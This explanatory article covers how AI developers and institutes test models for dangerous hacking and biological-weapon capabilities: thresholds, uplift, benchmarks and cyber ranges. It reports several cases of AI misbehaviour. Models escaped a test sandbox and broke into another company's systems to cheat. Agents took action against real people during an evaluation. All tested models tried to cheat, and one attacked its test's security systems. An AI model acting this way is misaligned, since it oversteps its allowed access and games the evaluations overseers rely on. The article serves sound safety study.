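# Early detection of dangerous AI capabilities in cyberattack and biological weapons

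## What early detection means and why it matters

Early detection of dangerous AI capabilities means trying to find out, before many people can use an AI model, whether it could seriously help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The companies that build the models do most of the testing. Government institutes and independent groups do the rest, usually with access that the companies grant them.

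On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that a few days of internal tests had found large gains in hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company confirmed the Critical rating and added more safeguards before releasing the model to the public on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

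### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could materially help cause severe harm, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Definitions of severe harm vary. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) considers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a definition that starts at more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds differ by a factor of a few hundred, so it helps to check which one a company is using when it calls a risk low.

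Many impressive AI skills are harmless. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, calls a skill "dangerous" only if it weakens a real obstacle on a believable path to harm. Such a skill is usually dual use, meaning that it serves both good and bad ends. For example, finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both repairing it and breaking in. In a US government competition that CSIS describes, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and wrote 11 patches. Removing the skill would take it away from defenders too, so much of the debate is about who gets access and when.

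Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. A model that only repeats what anyone could find with a search engine gives no uplift, even if its output looks alarming. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed. For example, Critical was a capability threshold for Astra.

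Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. It matters because models can have abilities that nobody has noticed. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had been in use for many months before researchers showed that the same model performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. Refusals can also hide ability, so testers often use a helpful-only model, a version that was not trained to refuse.

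A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot later withdraw access.

### Ability, inclination and harm

Public debate about a new model often fails to distinguish between what it can do, what it tends to do, and what harm would follow. One of these can be cause for concern when another is not, as with Astra.

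Astra was more capable at hacking than any earlier OpenAI model, but in one set of tests it seemed less inclined to misbehave than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking exercises and deliberately made the surrounding security systems available as targets that a model could attack instead of solving the exercise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. CSIS points out that a model can also be dangerous while behaving exactly as its makers intended, if it obediently helps a malicious user.

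Harm also depends on the safeguards around the model and on what the attacker still lacks. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. In CSIS's account of what attackers lack, a state laboratory starts with most of the money, staff, equipment and materials it needs, while a lone beginner starts with very little. AI can provide information and code, but it cannot supply a virus sample or a working laboratory. This is why beginners with a model can write much better laboratory plans, while a trial with 153 people found no significant effect on finishing the bench work.

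Testers start by measuring a model's abilities, even though the underlying concern is harm. Shevlane and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. CSIS instead wants every result tied to a particular actor and the obstacles that actor still faces. Both positions are reasonable, but the first has a practical advantage for early detection. While a model is still in training, its final safeguards do not exist yet and its inclinations may shift with the next round of training, but testers can already begin to measure its abilities. Early warnings are therefore about potential harm, and some of them will concern harm that never happens.

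### What "early" is measured against

The earliest opportunity to detect a dangerous capability comes before the model is finished. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test older and smaller models, forecast what a planned training run would produce, and repeat the tests regularly during the run. If the results are bad, the developer can still delay the run, change the data or the method, or settle for a weaker model. But the evidence is also weakest at this stage. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, and a test on a half-trained model may reveal little, as the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, acknowledges in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

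Once a model is trained, it exists as a file that can be stolen. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, bases its case for earlier testing on this risk in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It notes that a company can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it or taking it off the market, but stopping training can't prevent the theft of a model that is already trained. METR thinks the tests companies run just before release prevent many harms and should continue, but it argues that they come too late to address theft, misuse by a company's own staff, or a model that misbehaves while its makers are using it. At a minimum, it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before they use a model widely internally.

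Anthropic partly did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use an early version widely, from 24 February 2026. The review examined whether the model might be inclined to damage Anthropic's own systems. Testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic published the system card and said that only a small number of partners would get the model, for defensive work.

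An incident in July 2026 showed that METR's worry about the period before release was justified. OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No malicious customer was involved. Under a scheme that starts detection at public release, this incident would have happened before detection began.

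The next stage is limited release. The developer sees what real users do with the model while there are still few of them, and defenders can start fixing flaws before attackers have the same tool. Companies now plan for this stage. Anthropic (2026) describes one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and attributes the division to the model's powerful capabilities. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

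After general release, a developer can still add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. The Frontier Model Forum counts this as a safety margin, but one that helps much less against sudden, severe harm than against risks that build up gradually.

The last point on the scale comes when somebody else publishes an open-weight model of equal ability, which the original developer cannot control. Anyone can then use their own computers to remove the safeguards cheaply. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The article also says such models give users privacy, lower costs, and a tool that no supplier can switch off. At this stage, the remaining protections are outside the model. Software makers can patch vulnerabilities,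 and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that downloadable models trail the leading closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier measurements. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. If the hacking lag held for Astra, a downloadable model would match it between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess, because both closed models that GLM-5.2 matched predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. Downloadable models may take a different amount of time to match jumps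 that large.

The tests are not quick compared with these gaps. According to 2025 figures from the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with older models take a few days, and closer tests of a specific skill take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. If the first alarm comes in the week before a planned launch, the developer has to choose between delaying the launch and releasing the model with the tests unfinished.

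Some dangers need earlier warning than others. The Forum argues that misuse by people with few resources becomes a serious concern mainly once a model is widely available, so developers can deal with it closer to release. It wants earlier tests for abilities that a sophisticated thief would value, and for models that might act on their own or deceive their testers. This seems right, but it assumes that the developer can control the release, and a company that publishes its model's weights cannot correct a mistake afterward.

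### Where the testing came from

The idea took its present form in May 2023, when Shevlane and 20 coauthors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes published "Model evaluation for extreme risks." The paper proposed that developers test the most advanced models for abilities such as hacking and weapons acquisition, and for the inclination to use them. Developers would use the results in decisions about training, release and security. A little of this testing had already begun. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for the ability to spread and sustain themselves without human help, and OpenAI had examined GPT-4's skill at hacking and at buying certain chemicals. The paper also warned that people might trust the tests too much and that a badly run test could itself cause harm.

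OpenAI published its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A month later, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) proposed a "tripwire", a test whose result would signal the need for caution and further testing. To measure uplift directly, OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, then gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse. The study found at most a mild, statistically inconclusive benefit. The tripwire also had no agreed threshold because OpenAI could not say how large a benefit would matter, and this problem remains unsolved.

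Testing became routine over the next two years. AISI began evaluating models in November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in 2025, draws on evaluations of more than 30 models, using methods ranging from automatically marked questions to trials with human volunteers. By February 2025, according to METR, eight companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. By 2026 Anthropic was giving outside groups, including government bodies, access to test its models for hacking and weapons-related abilities. But testers have struggled to keep up. Weeks before a US deadline of 1 August for new testing standards, Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) described models advancing beyond what the available tests could measure. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*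 (2026) attributed part of the problem to the soaring cost of computing. The 2023 warning about harmful tests also came true for AISI as well as for OpenAI. During one of AISI's hacking evaluations, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and was not ready to resume most of its testing until around the start of October.

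### From threshold to action

Useful early warning requires a capability threshold, preferably chosen before any model's launch depends on where the threshold is set. Testers then need a test relevant to that threshold, and they need to work hard enough at drawing out the model's abilities to trust a low score. New models appear every few months, so a single score is soon out of date. Testers therefore need to track the trend in results, which can give some idea of when models will reach the next threshold.

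The next step is judgement, because no test measures a catastrophe directly. Judgement is becoming more important. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's most concrete tests, and that its conclusions relied increasingly on noisier evidence, such as trends and reports from its own staff. The last step is to act, by delaying a release, tightening security, limiting who can use the model or contacting a government. In August 2026 OpenAI acted because it "cannot rule out" that Astra had crossed the threshold, more than three weeks before it was ready to say that the model had done so.

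## Which cyber and biological capabilities count as dangerous

Developers base a capability threshold on a threat model, which describes a hypothetical attack. It covers who the attacker is, what they want, which steps they have to take, and where they would normally fail. A dangerous AI model would remove that last obstacle. Many disagreements about thresholds come from disagreements about the threat model.

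### From an attacker to a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how companies can identify dangerous hacking capabilities. They start from a terrible outcome, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and look at precedents like NotPetya, malicious software that did enormous damage around the world in 2017. They then choose an attacker with a given level of skill and money, list the steps the attacker would take to cause that outcome (the "kill chain"), and look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most people. For each bottleneck, they ask whether a model would help the attacker much more than other available tools.

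A small criminal group with little training that wants to shut down a company's network has to learn about the target, find a weakness, turn the weakness into a way in, spread to the machines that matter, and do its damage before anyone stops it. Learning about the target is fairly easy. But if the company keeps its software up to date, the group will probably fail to get in, because the company has already fixed the known weaknesses and finding a new one takes rare skill. Help with background research alone would leave the group roughly where it was, so the threshold should be whether a model can supply a working way in, which would change the outcome.

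The threshold for danger depends on the attacker. A state intelligence agency already employs people who can find and use new flaws, but it doesn't have enough of them. A model would make the agency more dangerous by doing the same work faster and against more targets at once. OpenAI's "High" level for hacking, one step below "Critical", describes a similar concern, covering models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

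Most company frameworks focus on attackers with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the frameworks generally leave out expert, well-funded attackers, who could do the most harm, and suggests that these attackers may gain less from AI at first. That suggestion became less plausible when Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

The Forum reports that most companies set limits on a model's abilities as a compromise between limiting training compute and limiting risk. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, while risk is closer to what people care about but nobody can estimate it reliably. The drawback of using abilities is that only the threat model connects them to harm, so a mistake in the threat model carries over into every test built on it.

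### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and running an attack

Finding a flaw means noticing that a program can do something its makers did not intend. Many flaws are of little use to an attacker. Building an exploit means turning a flaw into a working attack despite the protections in modern software. Running an operation covers everything else, including picking a target, moving between machines and recovering when something goes wrong. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. It might read code very well but lose track of a plan after an hour, or be unable to build new exploits but competently use old ones against organisations that never update their software.

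A high score on a hacking test may therefore reflect skill at only one part of an attack. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model known flaws, so Astra's perfect score was evidence of skill at building exploits. Evidence that Astra could also find new flaws came mainly from experts at OpenAI, who tried it on a browser and an operating system with extra protection against attack.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find new flaws and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems, with no human help. The second is that, when someone gives it no more than a broad goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on "hardened" targets and carry it out from start to finish. The evidence OpenAI published for Astra's rating mostly concerns the first condition. When it announced the rating,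 OpenAI described a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is a slightly weaker standard than no human help.

A model reaches the High level if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that would be useful in a real operation. Both criteria are easier to meet than those for Critical, because the model does not have to invent new strategies or succeed across many critical systems. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, about seven months before it rated Astra Critical.

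Whether a capability counts as dangerous depends a lot on how people interpret words such as "many", "hardened" and "reasonably". According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies have little agreement on what counts as good security practice, or on how much help is "significant". Two careful teams could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Other companies specify different parts of the threat. In the Forum's survey of wording as of January 2026, Amazon describes the attacker, someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. Meta describes the target, a corporate network with fully updated software and multi-factor login, which the model breaks into from start to finish without help. Google DeepMind describes the harm, asking whether the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".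 According to the Forum, almost all companies worry about models that make non-experts capable of sophisticated attacks and models that carry out whole attacks alone.

Anthropic is the exception, because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has no threshold for hacking. It does have thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it odd to leave hacking out of the core threat models, but accepts there is an argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough on its own. The lack of a threshold has not stopped Anthropic from acting, since it held Mythos Preview back from general release in April because of the model's hacking ability. But outsiders have no published hacking threshold in that policy to hold the company to.

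### Known weapons and new ones

A biological attack also has stages: broadly, choosing, obtaining, producing and releasing an agent. Beginners and experts tend to fail for different reasons. A person with a science degree but no laboratory experience could choose an agent that scientists have already described, but would probably lack the skill to make it. A well-funded professional team has much of that skill, but if it wants a new agent, it may need an insight that only a few people in the world could provide.

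Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons capabilities, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that currently limits the development of new weapons.

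The footnotes make CB-2 more precise. The attacker is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. The weapon could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Using the model, the team must be able to complete the whole process from design to release, which it could otherwise do only by recruiting one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists.

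The appropriate safeguards also depend on who the attacker is. With beginners, Anthropic has worried mostly about a jailbreak that large numbers of people could use, and much less about theft of the model. A state is more likely to be able to steal the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. For models that reach CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security that can resist well-staffed, well-funded attackers, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

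OpenAI draws a similar line in biology. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering work without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, based on the help a model gives attackers with low to medium resources.

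The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. The framework's yellow lines are early warning signs, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Its red lines mark intolerable risk, and crossing one means suspending development or release. To decide whether a model has crossed a line, the laboratory considers where people will use it and who might misuse it, as well as what it can do.

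| Framework and level | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Automates attacks on reasonably defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Helps a novice make a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical | Builds zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems, or plans and runs new kinds of attack | Enables an expert to make a dangerous new threat, or does the engineering through connected equipment |
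| Anthropic CB-1 | No threshold | Helps people with basic training make or obtain, and use, a known weapon |
| Anthropic CB-2 | No threshold | Replaces rare expertise for a well-funded team making a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | Adds expected harm at severe scale through high-impact attacks | Adds expected harm at severe scale by helping attackers with low to medium resources |
| Shanghai yellow line | Early warning: stronger safeguards, controlled release | Same |
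| Shanghai red line | Intolerable: suspend development or release | Same |

OpenAI's High level in biology is roughly CB-1. Its Critical level resembles CB-2, but it requires a model to enable experts, which is easier than replacing them. A model that enabled a struggling team of experts to succeed, without doing the work of any missing specialist, could be Critical by OpenAI's definition and still fall short of CB-2.

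### Hard cases

Suppose a company sells a model that only finds flaws, and sells it only to software makers who want to fix them. This model would not meet OpenAI's exploit condition, because it builds no exploits. That might soon change, because a software maker with a thousand flaw reports wants proof that each flaw is real, and a working exploit is very good proof. Once the model can build exploits, its ability counts as dangerous even if the customers are respectable, though their respectability is a reason to give them access.

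One of Meta's thresholds concerns a model that can find and exploit critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them. A model that made patching fast enough could therefore stay below this threshold. This definition is appealing because it accounts for the benefit to defenders, but a patch doesn't protect users until they install it. After the software's makers release a patch, an attacker may still have plenty of time to attack the users who are slowest to install it.

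CB-1 does not cover a model that speeds up experts but does nothing for beginners. CB-2 covers such a model only if it replaces rare expertise, and making a specialist twice as fast does not make the specialist unnecessary. Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5, which it judged to be "near the border" of CB-2. In an exercise on a crop disease, biologists without specialist knowledge who used the model mostly outperformed specialists who also used it. But the model rarely produced anything new, and it sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but expected it to speed up well-funded expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success" at developing new biological weapons.

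Anthropic then added filters to the public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, to restrict advanced biological research. This was sensible, but if a model below the threshold is worrying enough to need new restrictions, crossing the threshold is not the first warning.

CB-2 is also hard to test, because finding out whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist requires asking specialists, and there aren't many. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next model in the series, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls below CB-2. But it objects that the decision relied heavily on subjective evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

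A model that only repeats what a textbook says gives no uplift. Microsoft's lowest risk level for hacking covers roughly this kind of model, which helps gather public information about security threats but can't meaningfully plan or execute an attack. Most models do more than repeat, however. A beginner with a shelf of textbooks doesn't know which page applies, or what to do when the result differs from the book. A model that finds the right page, connects it to another field and corrects the reader's mistakes gives help that the textbooks don't. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model partly because it combined knowledge from different fields and saved even experts substantial time.

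The subject of a question is also a poor guide to whether answering it is dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist or a poisoner could ask about those components, and the same answer might help both.

### Was information ever the main obstacle?

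CB-1 rests on the disputed assumption that a model can supply much of what a beginner lacks. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argues in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that past programmes struggled with managing scientific work and with tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Some failed despite having money and trained scientists. If she is right, a beginner could get correct answers to every question from a model and still be far from having a weapon.

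Brent and McKelvey (2025) think this argument creates a false sense of security. Their paper for the research organisation RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, points to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and discusses past efforts to document how to produce viruses. Know-how is no longer tacit once somebody has written it down, and a model can learn from the text.

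The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can get past the barrier, at least in chemistry. It does not show how many others tried and gave up, and making an explosive is different from growing something alive. But even rare successes matter if one could kill thousands of people. A trial that measures the average beginner's performance provides little information about what the most persistent one in ten thousand could do.

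There is some evidence that the physical stages are still harder to help with. When Anthropic asked small teams to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos 5, non-experts said it helped least with obtaining and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps. But the teams only wrote plans, so the exercise didn't measure how much trouble they would have had in a laboratory.

Lack of information was probably one obstacle among several, and its importance depends on the attacker. The need for tacit knowledge is most reassuring when the attackers are beginners, who have very little of it. It is less reassuring for CB-2, because a professional team already has many of the practical skills and lacks a narrower kind of expertise.

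### Dangerous compared with what?

Companies disagree about the baseline for measuring uplift. Amazon's hacking threshold requires help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and those tools now include other AI models. Each release therefore raises the standard that the next model has to beat before it counts as dangerous. If five companies release equally dangerous models one after another, only the first might cross the threshold.

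In CB-2, Anthropic fixes the baseline at what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's High level for biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Because these baselines are fixed, a model still counts as dangerous even when a rival offers the same help for free.

The objection is that restricting such a model may achieve nothing, because the attacker will use the rival instead. Attackers do use the models available to them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking and biological misuse. Nearly all the cases involved its less powerful models. The only case involving the Fable and Mythos models was illicit distillation, which means training another model on their answers.

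A fixed baseline seems better for deciding whether to raise the alarm, because it tracks the total danger. Other models' existing capabilities matter more for deciding whether to release a new model. Anthropic's policy roughly follows this division. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to what rivals' models already make possible. If a release depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board.

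Even so, every company can make that argument at the same time. Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It reasoned that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This may be true, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for the total risk.

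### Changing a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. New wording, "functionally substitute", took effect on 26 May. Anthropic said the change was "to better track the threat model of concern". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) drew attention to the new wording in August, when Anthropic published a risk report that used it.

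The change in threshold made a practical difference. According to The Next Web, the August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. It is hard to see how the same finding could have fallen below a threshold of significant help. The change also came shortly before Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed near the new threshold. This does not prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to let a model through, but a company with that aim would have acted in much the same way.

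The new wording is defensible because it specifies a particular attacker, a complete task and a fixed point of comparison. "Significantly help" is the kind of phrase the Frontier Model Forum criticizes, because it is unclear how much help is significant. Companies also wrote their early thresholds before they knew much about the dangers. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic downgraded a threshold for models that can copy and sustain themselves without human help, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it first described, did not justify stronger safeguards.

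thezvi has two objections. One is that the new definition looks only at replacing scarce experts, which is a reasonable main scenario but may not be the only route to a new weapon. The other is about commitments in general. A threshold is supposed to work as a promise, and it loses much of its value if the company can rewrite it when the moment comes. People rushing to release a product will find reasons why this particular case shouldn't count, so thezvi wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they have come to think them mistaken.

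He would still let companies loosen their rules, because they would never dare to write strict rules if they could never relax them. But he wants much stronger grounds for a change, especially when a release is pending. He also thinks that Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions so far about what to release and when look good, regardless of their thresholds.

The new definition is clearer, but it leads to a later warning. By the time a model can replace a world-leading specialist through an entire weapons project, most of the danger is already present. Anthropic could have kept "significantly help" as an earlier threshold with milder consequences, much like a yellow line in the Shanghai framework. In its policy, the company already suggests adding such thresholds for AI that automates research.

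## Testing hacking ability

To find out whether a model has crossed a hacking threshold, testers give it exercises ranging from small puzzles to attacks on software that millions of people use. More realistic exercises are better evidence of how the model would perform in a real attack, but they take longer and cover only a few targets, so most testers combine several kinds.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

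A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise. The tester gives the model a deliberately vulnerable target, and the model has to find the weakness and exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Testers only have to check whether the model retrieved the string, so they can run many tasks with little effort and compare models released years apart.

AISI sorts its tasks into four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at the top level, "expert". A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

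These tasks leave out most of what makes a real attack difficult. Each one isolates a particular skill, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, often over days or weeks. The designer has also made sure that each task can be solved, whereas a real target may have no weakness that the attacker can exploit.

The tasks are also becoming too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company has retired the capture-the-flag set it used to assess its High level because the set is saturated, meaning models score too high for it to distinguish between them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the institute's six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

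Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, has a set of 22 short exercises called Atomic Challenges. Astra solved 20 of them. Its average success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% at evasion, or staying unnoticed. Evasion would matter a lot against a company with people watching its network, so the lower score is probably more informative.

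A captured flag doesn't always prove that the model has the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study tried to get around the rules, sometimes by doing things the rules explicitly prohibited. Testers therefore have to check how a model got the flag, which makes automatic marking less convenient.

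### Benchmarks built on known flaws

More realistic tests use flaws from real software. Because these flaws are already known and fixed, testers have a reference answer and can publish the test without revealing an unpatched weakness. Three such benchmarks appear often in company reports. Two of them use V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

| Benchmark | Flaws | What the model receives | What counts as success |
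|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 historical flaws | A description of the flaw | Crashing the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | Source code, a description, the repair and debugging tools | Progress through 16 stages; making the target run the attacker's own code earns full marks |
| ExploitGym | 869 in the version OpenAI used, from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system | Source materials, a description and proof that the flaw can be triggered | Making the target run the attacker's own code by means of the intended flaw |

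CyberGym is the easiest of the three because it only requires crashing a program, which is much easier than taking control of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that CyberGym is essentially saturated. About 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and Anthropic has reported that the best models can crash the program more than 95% of the time if crashes from any flaw count, not just the one described.

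When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it found that no public test of exploit building was hard enough to measure the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared soon afterward, and Anthropic worked with the researchers who made them. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 40%, Mythos Preview 69% and Mythos 5 78%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Astra later scored 100%, but OpenAI combined the progress from five attempts at each flaw, and Anthropic may have counted differently. Anthropic reports that its next model, Mythos 5.1, matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's hacking tests.

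ExploitGym is stricter about success. It gives no credit for partial progress, and an AI judge checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. But its default setup turns off standard software protections that ExploitBench leaves on. Some tasks are also impossible. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the original 898 flaws could lead to the required result.

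Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch. If a similar ceiling applies to the version of the test OpenAI used, Astra solved about two thirds of the solvable tasks.

All three benchmarks give the model a description of a flaw that someone else has already found, so they don't test whether it can find one itself. SEC-bench Pro, which OpenAI also uses, does test this, with 183 confirmed flaws in two browser engines. Marking this test is harder because a model can trigger a real flaw other than the one listed. OpenAI found that the public marking software could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, which limited how high a model could score. OpenAI therefore added another AI agent to check the work.

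### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a whole multi-step attack. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a small company's network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

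The newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones.

Both versions had the same name, and a government that relied on the first result would have underestimated the model. AISI also concludes that a later version of one model can noticeably change estimates of what the best models can do.

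Neither range had active defenders or common defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In April 2026 the institute said it would build harder ranges, including some with monitoring and live responses to attacks.

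The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

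GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the first Astra, solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. The first Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the first Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

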